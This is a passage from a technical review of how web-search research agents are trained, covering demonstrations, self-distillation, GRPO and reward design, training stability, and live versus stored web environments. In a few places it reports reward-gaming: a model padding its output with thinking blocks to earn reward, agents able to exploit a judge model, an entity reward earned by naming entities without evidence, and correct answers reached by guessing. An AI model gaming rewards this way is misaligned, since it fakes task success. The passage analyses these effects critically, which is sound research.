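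General practice with tools may not be enough to teach models web search. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MidTool*, mid-trained small Qwen models on 20.3 billion tokens of documentation, code and tool-use examples. The models improved at function calling and browser automation but still scored zero on web search. Jiang and colleagues conclude that deep search probably needs its own data. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the models without this mid-training also scored zero, so the test may have been too hard for models of this size.

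Mid-training can also reduce the need for long demonstrations later. *ZGCM-1* reports that, after long-context mid-training, demonstrations of moderate length were enough for the model to work reliably with 256,000 tokens.

### How far demonstrations go on their own

Du and colleagues trained OpenSeeker in a single run on 10,300 English and 1,400 Chinese demonstrations, with no mid-training or RL of their own. It scored 48.4% on BrowseComp-ZH, compared with 46.7% for Tongyi DeepResearch, which went through every training stage. That lead is only about five of the 289 questions, and Tongyi scored 43.4% on the English BrowseComp, far ahead of the 29.5% OpenSeeker scored on a sample of it. OpenSeeker also started from a Qwen model already trained in step-by-step reasoning, so demonstrations alone do not account for its ability.

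Training the OpenResearcher student on its 55,000 demonstrations took about eight hours on eight H100 GPUs. The student scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 20.8% for Nemotron-3-Nano, NVIDIA's own model from the same family. On the live web it scored 26.3% on BrowseComp, even though all its demonstrations came from stored pages. More demonstrations do not guarantee a better agent. Du and colleagues list a version of another agent, MiroThinker, that had 147,000 training examples and scored 10.6%.

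A small set of demonstrations can still be valuable as preparation for RL. Li and colleagues trained WebSailor on just over 2,000 demonstrations as a "cold start" before RL, then compared it with a model that went through RL without them. The model without demonstrations improved more during RL but finished clearly behind, especially on BrowseComp, and never learned to make as many tool calls. It probably succeeded too rarely at first for RL to have much to reinforce.

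### What the student inherits

A teacher model must already be good at the task, but it can have open weights, as the teachers for OpenResearcher, WebSailor and Tongyi DeepResearch did. Some dependence on closed systems remains. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 models to write part of MidTool's data. Anyone can run GPT-OSS-120B, but OpenAI has not released its training data.

Students also tend to remain weaker than their teachers. With the same three tools, the teacher GPT-OSS-120B scored 62.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, about seven points above the OpenResearcher student. The Tongyi team warns that imitation alone tends to produce "mimicry without exploration". WebSailor-V2 offers some support for this, since its BrowseComp score rose from 24.4% after training on demonstrations to 35.3% after RL.

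Skills learned by imitation may also be easy to lose. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) describes further training of research agents on questions about long documents. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the agents could improve more on long documents but became worse at research.

Rejection sampling checks the final answer, so it can accept a lucky guess or a badly supported conclusion. OpenResearcher reports that in about 5% of correct attempts on BrowseComp-Plus, the agent never opened a page marked as containing the evidence. Some of those attempts may have relied on search snippets, but others were probably guesses. A student model trained on such attempts learns to sometimes skip the evidence.

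Yet the same developers found that filtering by correctness made almost no difference to the student's score. A student trained only on correct trajectories scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, one trained only on incorrect trajectories scored 55.1%, and one trained on both scored 54.5%. With about 830 questions, these differences are well within chance. The incorrect trajectories had already passed the checks for format and completion, and they were longer, averaging 72 tool calls against 38, so the student may have learned just as much from them about how to search. The comparison measured only accuracy on one benchmark and could have missed other effects, such as a greater tendency to give unsupported answers.

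The evidence available to the teacher mattered far more. In a smaller run, the student's score fell to 6.4% when the developers removed the pages they had added to support the answers.

### Agents that train their successors

A trained agent can produce the next set of demonstrations itself, which would remove the need for a stronger teacher. This can work because the stored answers add information that the agent lacks. OpenResearcher's teacher succeeded on 56.7% of single attempts but solved 79.2% of the questions at least once in 16 tries. A model with that record could train on correct demonstrations for nearly four fifths of the questions. It would have no correct demonstrations for the rest, and it would also train on any lucky guesses that passed the filter.

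The Tongyi team describes such a cycle as an advantage of synthetic data but reports no before-and-after scores. *AREX* describes its agent as recursively self-improving, meaning that the agent refines its answer to a question over several rounds. The agent's training demonstrations came from strong teacher models.

In *self-distillation*, a model learns from its own output. Some of these methods give the teacher extra information instead of using a stronger model. In *Search-E1* (2026), the teacher is a fixed copy of the student that also receives $s$, an outline of the searches from one of the model's own successful attempts. At each point $h_t$ in a new attempt by the student, training reduces the difference between their predictions,

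$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid h_t, s)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The outline leaves out the retrieved passages and the final answer. Otherwise the teacher could predict the answer without searching, and the student would learn to answer without evidence.

Agents can also learn to handle long documents better from data they generate themselves. In the study of long-document training, the developers turned the agents' own research rollouts into questions about long documents, and training on these consistently improved the agents' long-document scores. Failed rollouts were useful too, because they contained more confusing material. The improvement carried over to searching only after another round of RL on research tasks.

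An agent that distils itself over several rounds can collapse. *ReSAIL* (2026) is designed to prevent this by concentrating training on the steps where the teacher's extra information changes its predictions most. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compares ten self-distillation methods with GRPO on four agent benchmarks and three model sizes. No method was consistently better, some runs with good final scores were unstable during training, and more computation did not reliably help.

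## Reinforcement learning for multi-step search

Once a model has learned the basics from demonstrations, reinforcement learning can improve it without a teacher. Most open projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant.

### The GRPO update

Suppose the model makes $G$ attempts at one question and they earn the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. GRPO gives each attempt an *advantage*, which measures how it did relative to the rest of its group:

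$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$.

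If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) The model learns nothing from the group, which took just as much computation to produce. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, only about 8% of its groups of eight will contain both right and wrong attempts, so RL on hard questions goes badly without a competent starting model.

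The update itself maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}} \sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j} m_{i,j}\, \min\Big(\rho_{i,j} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}\big(\rho_{i,j},\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big) A_i\Big)\right],$$

$$\rho_{i,j} = \frac{\pi_\theta(x_{i,j} \mid x_{i,<j})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_{i,j} \mid x_{i,<j})}.$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and groups of attempts. $x_{i,j}$ is token $j$ of attempt $i$, and $x_{i,<j}$ is everything before it, including the question and any tool results. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that made the attempts, $\pi_\theta$ is the version in training, and their ratio $\rho_{i,j}$ measures how much more likely the new version is to write that token. The mask $m_{i,j}$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for the prompt and tool results, as in supervised fine-tuning. Without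 the mask, a successful attempt would also reinforce the text of every web page the agent opened.

The clip function limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. If a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 10% and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ is 0.28, the objective does not reward raising that probability above 12.8%. In a wrong attempt, with $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2, it does not reward lowering the probability below 8%. *Clip-higher* sets the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one, which leaves more room for the probabilities of rare actions to increase. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* lists clip-higher among its modifications. But the Tongyi team also samples every attempt from the latest model, so the ratio stays at 1 and neither limit should ever apply, which makes it unclear what clip-higher adds.

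Tongyi DeepResearch and WebSailor-V2 also leave out the division by $\sigma$, so the advantages in the example become $+0.75$ and $-0.25$. This puts less emphasis on rare successes. When only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. Both teams compare each attempt with the mean of the *other* attempts, which only multiplies every advantage by 8/7 in a group of eight.

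### Search-R1 and the choice of reward

Much of this work builds on Search-R1, which Bowen Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model writes its reasoning, search queries and answer between fixed markers, and the harness inserts the retrieved passages between separate markers. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), Search-R1 rewards answers that exactly match the stored answer and trains the model with either GRPO or an older algorithm, PPO.

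Exact match is cheap but strict. If the stored answer is "Luther Gulick", an agent that writes "Luther Halsey Gulick" scores 0. The usual alternative is a word-overlap score called F1, which combines *precision* (the share of the agent's words that are in the stored answer) and *recall* (the share of the stored words that the agent wrote):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

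The longer name has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.8. But "Luther Vandross" scores 0.5 for getting the first name right. Most agents trained on harder questions use a judge model, which would probably accept the longer name and reject "Luther Vandross". *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of agents from Salesforce trained with a judge that gives 1 if the answer means the same as the stored one and 0 otherwise. These agents also train on reports, which need a more complicated reward. A judge costs more to run and can make mistakes, which the agent may learn to exploit during RL.

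### A controlled study of prompts, rewards and optimisers

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* changes one component of Search-R1 at a time. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. After 600 training steps on eight A100 GPUs, the researchers measured exact-match accuracy on seven question sets.

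| Prompt, reward and optimiser | 7B accuracy (%) | 3B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Thinking, exact match, PPO (Search-R1) | 40.3 | 28.9 |
| Fast Thinking, exact match, PPO | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| Fast Thinking, F1, PPO | 39.1 | 28.8 |
| Fast Thinking, F1 with penalties, PPO | 42.9 | 32.1 |
| Fast Thinking, exact match, GRPO | 43.3 | 31.5 |
| Fast Thinking, exact match, REINFORCE | 43.7 | 32.8 |
| Fast Thinking, F1 with penalties, REINFORCE | 44.2 | 33.1 |

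RL itself made a much bigger difference than any of these choices. An untrained 7B model with the same search tool scored 17.2%, and a model trained with RL but without search scored 27.6%.

**Prompt.** The Slow Thinking prompt, which is Search-R1's, requires the model to reason in a marked block whenever it receives new information. The Fast Thinking prompt leaves this out and lets the model search or answer directly. It did slightly better on average, although the 7B model lost ground on two of the four multi-hop sets. The clearer benefit was stability. Under the Slow Thinking prompt, training eventually collapsed as the model produced more and more thinking blocks. Shortly before the collapse, attempts with more blocks tended to earn higher rewards (a correlation of 0.43, against roughly zero in a stable run), so the model may have learned to add blocks for their own sake. In one example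 from after the collapse, the agent retrieves a passage dating the first Curious George book to 1941, then repeats the year in block after block without answering. (The stored answer was 1939, so it would have scored zero anyway.)

The study also found that attempts with longer reasoning were correct less often. This is weak evidence that longer reasoning hurts accuracy, since harder questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

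**Reward.** Training with F1 as the reward did worse than training with exact match, even when F1 was the test metric (47.1% against 49.6% for the 7B model). Early in training, the F1 reward led to answers about 18% longer on average. Later, the model answered fewer questions and its overall score collapsed, although its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly steady. The paper attributes this to the fact that no answer and a wrong answer both earn zero, which gives the model no incentive to attempt one.

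This explanation seems incomplete, because the same is true of exact match. If anything, F1 gives the model more reason to answer, since a wrong answer can still earn partial credit. The remedy did work, however:

$$R_{F1+} = R_{F1} - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer now costs less than silence. With these penalties F1 overtook exact match, but the study did not add the same penalties to exact match, so the improvement may have little to do with word overlap. The search penalty also discourages the model from answering directly when it already knows the answer.

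PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE differ mainly in what they compare a reward with. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward from each point in the attempt. GRPO uses the mean reward of a group of attempts at the same question. REINFORCE can use the raw reward or subtract a simple baseline. In the study, REINFORCE was the most accurate and needed the fewest searches, averaging 1.35 per question for the 7B model, against 1.44 for GRPO and 1.97 for PPO. PPO's model made about two searches whether the question was easy or hard. GRPO often collapsed during training.

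The paper attributes REINFORCE's stability to the absence of a baseline, but its appendix describes both REINFORCE and GRPO as estimating a baseline from five attempts per question. The stability therefore probably comes from some other implementation detail. For the 7B model, the two methods also differ in accuracy by only 0.4 points.

The best combination, called Search-R1++, gained about four points over the researchers' reproduction of Search-R1, though they could not match the scores originally reported for Search-R1. These results all come from small models that search once or twice per question. The 3B model always settled on exactly one search, whichever optimiser trained it. The rankings may well differ for agents that make a hundred tool calls.

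### One score for many searches

An agent may make 40 searches and receive a single score. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token the model wrote in an attempt, so in the group of eight, an excellent search in a wrong attempt gets $-0.58$ and a pointless one in a correct attempt gets $+1.73$. Working out which steps helped or hurt the result is called the *credit assignment* problem.

Comparing attempts partly shows which searches helped. If the same search appears in both correct attempts and in three of the six wrong ones, its advantages add up to $2 \times 1.73 - 3 \times 0.58 \approx +1.7$, and training makes that search more likely. For a search that appears in half of each group, one correct attempt and three wrong ones, the advantages add up to about zero. With enough attempts, useful searches should become more likely relative to useless ones. In long investigations, though,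 two attempts rarely reach the same situation, so it takes many attempts to average out the luck.

#### Partial credit for entities

Zhao, Li and colleagues use information that developers normally throw away. When a program builds a synthetic question, it knows every entity on the path to the answer. Their method, E-GRPO, gives a wrong attempt partial credit for the entities it found:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ \alpha\,\hat\gamma_i & \text{if it is wrong,} \\ 0 & \text{if the attempt has a format error or exceeds a limit.} \end{cases}$$

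$\hat\gamma_i$ is the agent's match rate, meaning the share of the entities that it names in its thoughts, divided by the highest match rate in the group. An agent that correctly identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director therefore scores higher than one that identifies none of them. Before training on this reward, Zhao, Li and colleagues compared correct and failed attempts at the same questions. The correct attempts had a higher average match rate on 1,939 questions and a lower one on 487.

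Of the values tried for $\alpha$, 0.3 worked best. If one wrong attempt in the group of eight names all the entities and the other five wrong attempts name none, the first attempt's advantage rises from $-0.58$ to about $+0.03$, so training does little to encourage or discourage it. The advantages of the other five fall to $-0.68$.

The model can now also learn from a group with no correct answer, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\alpha$ in such a group, because $\alpha$ multiplies every reward. If one of eight wrong attempts contains all the entities and the rest contain none, it gets an advantage of $+2.65$, the same as if it had been the only correct attempt. Training then reinforces the whole attempt, including its wrong answer.

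E-GRPO still improved on ordinary GRPO. For a 7B model trained using a stored copy of Wikipedia, the average score over seven question sets was 60.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 61.4% after GRPO and 64.2% after E-GRPO. A 30B model trained on the live web also made fewer tool calls with E-GRPO than with GRPO.

The reward depends only on whether exact names appear in the agent's thoughts, so an agent can earn it by naming an entity without finding any evidence for it. *Chaining the Evidence* describes a stricter version that also requires correct citations for the hidden entities and a connected chain of evidence leading to the answer.

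#### Rewards for single steps

Another approach is to score each search directly. IGPO rewards a search according to how much it increases the model's own probability of producing the stored answer $y^*$:

$$r_t = \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid h_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid h_{t-1}),$$

where $h_t$ is the history after search $t$. If a search raises the probability from 5% to 60%, it earns $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$.

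*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares IGPO with two other step-level methods, GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, and with a reward for the final answer only. GiGPO finds similar situations in different attempts and compares what the agent did next. Tree-GRPO branches an attempt partway through, so several continuations share a beginning. All four methods used the same 9,000 training questions and the same GRPO objective. The table gives average exact-match accuracy on five question sets, in per cent.

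| Model and tool-call format | Final answer only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The simplest reward performed best in three of the five settings. IGPO nearly matched it on the strongest model but failed badly on the base model, probably because a weak model's probability estimates are a poor indication of whether a search helped.

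Step-level rewards also changed how the agents searched, and not always for the better. IGPO rewards every informative search, and on Qwen3-8B it produced agents that searched more but often retrieved documents they had already seen. GiGPO discounts rewards so that steps near the end of an attempt earn more, and its agents wrote better queries but stopped sooner. Better answers after RL don't necessarily come from better queries. With the final-answer reward, the trained model's queries found 37.2% of the relevant documents, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model's queries from the same point, though they repeated earlier results less.

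The experiments in the table allowed at most four tool calls, which leaves few steps to divide credit among. Zhao, Ding and colleagues also tried limits of up to 32 calls with Qwen3-8B, but the step-level methods did not benefit from the higher limits. Training with the final-answer reward, GiGPO or IGPO gave scores about 5% higher with a limit of four than with a limit of 32, while Tree-GRPO stayed at around 44%. However, eight searches are almost always enough for these questions, so step-level rewards could still matter more on harder ones.

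A correct final answer can also come from memory. Zhao, Ding and colleagues found that 3,321 of their 9,000 questions lacked supporting pages in the standard 2018 Wikipedia collection. The model trained on final answers still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, and 831 of them on every attempt. For the other 866, only some attempts were correct, and training may have rewarded lucky recall as if it were good searching. Adding the missing pages raised scores by two to six points, more than the differences between algorithms. The Tongyi DeepResearch and WebSailor-V2 papers similarly conclude that good data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of RL algorithm.

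### Keeping training stable

RL on long searches can improve an agent for hundreds of training steps and then make it much worse. In experiments by Zhao, Ding and colleagues, the best version of a model usually came from the first half of training. When training repeated 9,000 or 15,000 questions over several passes, at least one method later collapsed. A single pass over 45,000 questions made training smoother for the final-answer reward and GiGPO, but the best scores were about the same.

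A malformed tool call, such as one with a misplaced marker, can end a search that was going well. Nguyen and colleagues' harness first tries to repair the call, and if that fails, it sends an error message so the model can try again. They drop attempts that still end in an invalid format. The Tongyi team relies on demonstrations to teach the format and gives no separate reward for it. Results also depend on the format. Qwen3-8B scored seven points higher with the Hermes format, which it had learned before RL, than with Search-R1's markers. Qwen2.5-7B-Base could not write Hermes calls reliably, and its training failed completely.

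**Attempts that never finish.** An attempt that reaches the length limit has no answer and gets a reward of zero. For WebSailor-V2, Li and colleagues found that training on all such failures could lead to "format collapse" after a long run. They and the Tongyi team therefore exclude some failed attempts from the loss, including those that reach the limit. Zhao, Li and colleagues do this too, but still count the excluded attempts when they calculate the group's mean and standard deviation. If two of the six wrong attempts in the example reach the limit, the correct ones keep their advantage of $+1.73$, but training does not make the thousands of tokens in the unfinished ones less likely, and many of those tokens may be sensible. The drawback is that the agent receives no direct penalty for failing to finish.

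**Runaway length.** Nguyen and colleagues noticed that an 8B agent was making more and more tool calls while its reward and test scores fell. It was repeating identical calls. They traced this to long attempts, which contribute more steps to each batch and so dominate the loss. Their remedy is to divide the advantage by the number of steps $T_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma\, T_i}.$$

If a correct attempt has 10 steps, a wrong one has 50, and each step counts equally, their total weights are $10 \times 1.73 = 17.3$ and $50 \times (-0.58) \approx -29$, so the failure outweighs the success. Dividing each attempt's advantage by its number of steps makes the totals $+1.73$ and $-0.58$ whatever the lengths. With this change, tool use grew more slowly and performance improved. It remains unclear why long failures became more common before the change, since their advantages were negative. The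 correction also makes the penalty per step smaller in a long failure than in a short one, which could in principle encourage longer attempts again.

Nguyen and colleagues also limit the ratio of successes to failures in each group, and they restart some attempts from the middle. Restarting gives the model more practice with the late stages of a search. It also helps with credit assignment, because the attempts in a restarted group share a history and differences in reward must come from what the agent did afterwards.

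Generating a large batch of attempts and then making many small updates is efficient, but the later updates train the model on attempts made by an older version of itself. Zhao, Ding and colleagues kept each update at 16 examples and increased the batch from 32 to 512. Qwen3-8B generally performed worse with larger batches, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly changed. The Tongyi team avoids the problem by always sampling from the latest model. It also replaces questions the agent has mastered with harder ones from an automatically refilled reserve, so that fewer groups of attempts are all correct.

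*Entropy*, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, stayed roughly steady during RL for both WebSailor-V2 and Tongyi DeepResearch. Neither model settled on one way of doing things and stopped exploring, which is a common worry in RL. Li and colleagues, who add no explicit bonus for exploration, suspect that the web's changing responses prevent this.

### KARL's off-policy method

*KARL* takes the opposite approach to stale attempts. It generates a large set of attempts with one fixed version of the model, trains on the whole set, and only then generates more. This is *off-policy* training, because the model learns from attempts that its current version did not make.

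Their method, OAPL, starts from the goal of maximising reward while staying close to the fixed model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

$x$ is the question, $y$ an attempt, $r$ its reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the pull towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This problem has an exact solution $\pi^*$, which satisfies

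$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

The developers estimate $V^*$ from the group of attempts and then train the model to make the two sides equal, by minimising the squared difference:

$$\min_\pi \sum_x \sum_{i=1}^{G} \left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y_i) - \hat V^*(x)\big)\right)^2.$$

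As with GRPO, only tokens the model wrote count towards the probabilities. With two correct attempts in eight and $\beta = 1$, $\hat V^* = \ln(0.25e + 0.75) \approx 0.36$. The target for a correct attempt is then $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$, which means making it $e^{0.64} \approx 1.9$ times as likely as before. A wrong attempt should become about 0.7 times as likely. A smaller $\beta$ would ask for bigger changes. (In practice, KARL uses one value of $\beta$ to estimate $V^*$ and another in the loss.)

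Each target specifies how the new model should differ from the one that made the attempts, so the attempts remain usable as the model changes during training. The developers can also reuse one set of attempts to test different training settings. They report stable training of a large model without the clipping and other corrections that GRPO often needs. However, their main results compare KARL with other companies' models rather than with GRPO on the same data, so they show that the method works but don't show whether it works better than GRPO.

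After each round, the improved model becomes the new $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Three rounds of training on questions that call for short biomedical reports raised the score on that task from 66.0 to 85.0. On BrowseComp-style training questions, the original model typically took 50 steps and often used up its limit of 200. After one round, the typical attempt took 20 steps, although on a new set of questions.

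### What RL adds to supervised fine-tuning

Two groups report scores both before and after RL on the same tests, including xbench-DeepSearch, a set of professional search tasks.

| Agent and stage (score, %) | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-V2 (30B), fine-tuning | 24.4 | 28.3 | 66.0 | 61.7 |
| WebSailor-V2 (30B), then RL | 35.3 | 44.1 | 74.1 | 73.7 |
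| Zhao, Li and colleagues (30B), fine-tuning | 10.8 | 23.8 | 45.0 | 43.7 |
| Then GRPO | 12.3 | 25.7 | 47.6 | 45.3 |
| Or E-GRPO | 12.9 | 26.4 | 48.5 | 46.7 |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues (7B), fine-tuning | 5.7 | 13.2 | 31.7 | 37.3 |
| Then GRPO | 6.3 | 17.5 | 33.0 | 40.7 |
| Or E-GRPO | 9.3 | 18.1 | 36.9 | 42.0 |

RL added almost 11 points to WebSailor-V2's BrowseComp score but only 1.5 to that of a similar-sized model that Zhao, Li and colleagues trained with GRPO. They used just 1,000 RL questions so that they could compare algorithms with few resources, while WebSailor-V2 began RL from a much stronger model and kept updating its training questions. The value of RL seems to depend heavily on these conditions. For the 7B model, giving partial credit for entities added more to the BrowseComp score than ordinary GRPO had, but at 30B the two methods differed by only 0.6 points, which could be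 chance.

Nguyen and colleagues applied RL directly to models that could already reason, and they measured the effect of the harness separately. For QwQ-32B, putting the whole history into one message and dropping old reasoning raised the score on FRAMES, a set of multi-hop questions, from 58.0% to 68.0% without any training. RL then raised it to 72.0%, so RL contributed four of the 14 points gained over the original model.

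RL may only make a model more consistent on questions it could already solve. One test is to give the model several attempts and count a question as solved if any of them succeeds. On GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, RL improved WebSailor-V2's first attempts much more than its best of three, which suggests the gain was mostly in consistency. On BrowseComp both scores rose, so the agent was probably solving new questions too. *KARL* provides stronger evidence that RL can extend what a model can solve. After three rounds on the biomedical task, the better of two attempts by the trained model beat the best of sixteen by the original.

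*KARL* also compares RL with imitation more directly. Its developers trained one agent with RL on two tasks and another by fine-tuning the original model on attempts from two RL-trained specialists. Both agents did well on the tasks they were trained on. Combining several parallel attempts raised the fine-tuned agent's average from 69.1 to 75.3 on those tasks, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on four tasks it had not been trained on. The RL-trained agent improved on both sets of tasks.

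## Practising on the live web, a stored web or a simulated one

During RL, an agent can make tens of millions of searches. Developers can send them to a real search engine, to a stored collection of pages with its own search engine, or to a language model that imitates a search engine. The choice affects the cost and speed of training and what the agent learns.

### What live practice costs

For the 4-billion-parameter agent that Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, describe, each training step used 128 questions with eight attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts. Suppose every attempt makes 20 searches and opens 10 pages. Qu and colleagues quote $1 per 1,000 searches from Serper, which sells access to Google results, and about $0.50 per 1,000 pages from Jina Reader, which fetches pages and converts them to plain text. One step then costs

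$$1{,}024 \times (20 \times \$0.001 + 10 \times \$0.0005) = \$25.60,$$

and a run of 700 steps costs about $17,900. With SerpAPI, a competitor that charges $5 per 1,000 searches, the run costs about $75,300. The actual run was larger, partly because the agent learned to send several queries at once. It made 45.8 million searches and 27.4 million page requests, which would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 on the live web.

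Live tools are also slow. A search takes about 1.5 seconds and fetching a page takes 7.9 seconds, so an attempt in the example spends nearly two minutes waiting if it makes its calls one at a time. Qu and colleagues' stored web cut the wait to about five seconds.

Even if each tool call has only a 1% chance of failing, about 26% of attempts with 30 calls will have at least one failure. An agent that searched well may then get no reward. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* adds that developers cannot easily tell whether a bad result came from the agent or from an unreliable tool.

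### Making live search more reliable

The Tongyi team put a management layer between the agent and its tools. It limits requests per second, reuses the stored result when the agent repeats a call, retries calls that time out, and switches to a backup search service if the main one fails. In the example, retrying each failed call once would reduce the share of attempts with a failure from 26% to 0.3% if failures are independent. Real outages last longer than one call, so a backup matters. *REDSearcher* uses a similar server with fallbacks for searching and fetching pages.

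*ModalSearcher* (2026) describes an agent that searches for both text and images. Each group of attempts at the same question shares saved tool results, which reduces cost and makes search results more stable. This should also make comparisons between attempts fairer, since two that send the same query get the same results.

Even with these precautions, the Tongyi team did its early experiments offline, with local search tools and a 2024 copy of Wikipedia. For final training it moved to the live web, which it considers the most realistic setting. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), WebSailor-V2 followed the same pattern.

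### Storing part of the web

To build a stored web, developers collect pages and use a model to turn each one into a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search engine turns the agent's query into a vector too and returns the pages whose vectors are closest to it. The agent can keep the same tools when it moves to the live web. For *DEEPRUBRIC*, the search tool used stored Wikipedia pages and scientific papers during training, then Google during tests.

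A stored collection has to contain the evidence for the training questions. For OpenResearcher, Li and colleagues began with 15 million pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They searched the live web once for each of their 6,000 questions, using the question and its answer as the query, and added about 10,000 supporting pages. The teacher model made 5.76 million searches in this collection. The same number of searches would have cost $5,760 with Serper or $28,800 with SerpAPI. *SearchMaster* (2026) later reused the collection for RL.

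Without the added pages, the teacher's rate of finding supporting evidence fell from 29.5% to 1.7%, but its accuracy fell only from 56.9% to 43.8%. The teacher was presumably answering many questions from memory or other pages, which may explain why a student trained on those attempts did so badly.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a test with a much smaller collection of 100,195 pages, covering 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The team gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for missing pages. To make the search harder, the team added misleading pages, which it found by splitting each question into about seven simpler searches. Even so, roughly one page in 20 is evidence for some question, whereas the pages that Li and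 colleagues added make up only one in 1,500 of the pages in their collection. *CORE* (2026) includes a much harder version that uses BrowseComp-Plus questions with a general collection of 553 million pages.

Qu and colleagues expanded their set of questions and their collection of web pages together. A model wrote questions from sources such as Wikipedia and BBC News, and they deleted each source page so that the agent would have to find the fact elsewhere. They then searched for each question with Serper and added the pages it returned. After two rounds, the collection had grown from about 10 million pages to 32 million, covering more than a million domains.

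The searches for this expansion cost about $220. That figure excludes the servers that hold the collection and the fetching of the 22 million new pages, which would have cost about $11,000 at Jina Reader's price. To keep the index small and fast, Qu and colleagues store one vector per page, based on its title and a summary. This probably makes details deep in a long page harder to find.

### From stored pages to the live web

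Skills learned on stored pages seem to carry over to the live web. After RL in its stored web, LiteResearcher's live-web score rose from 55.6% to 71.3% on GAIA and from 9.5% to 20.3% on BrowseComp. Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 1.7 billion parameters on a 2022 web snapshot (*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*). With live search, it averaged 66.0% on seven sets of multi-hop questions.

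It is less clear whether stored pages are better than the live web for training. Qu and colleagues compare their agent, LiteResearcher, with AgentCPM-Explore, a model of the same size trained on the live web, which scored 63.9% on GAIA and 24.1% on BrowseComp. LiteResearcher scored much higher on GAIA, but it did better on BrowseComp only after its developers added a method for summarising its history, which raised its score to 27.5%. The projects also used different training data, so the environment may explain little of the difference. OpenResearcher's student model led NVIDIA's own model by 34 points on BrowseComp-Plus, but by only about 16 on BrowseComp with live search.

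*MetaResearcher* (2026) objects that LiteResearcher's world never updates or contradicts itself, so an agent cannot learn to deal with changing or conflicting information. The objection is right about updates, but real pages often disagree, and a stored copy preserves those disagreements.

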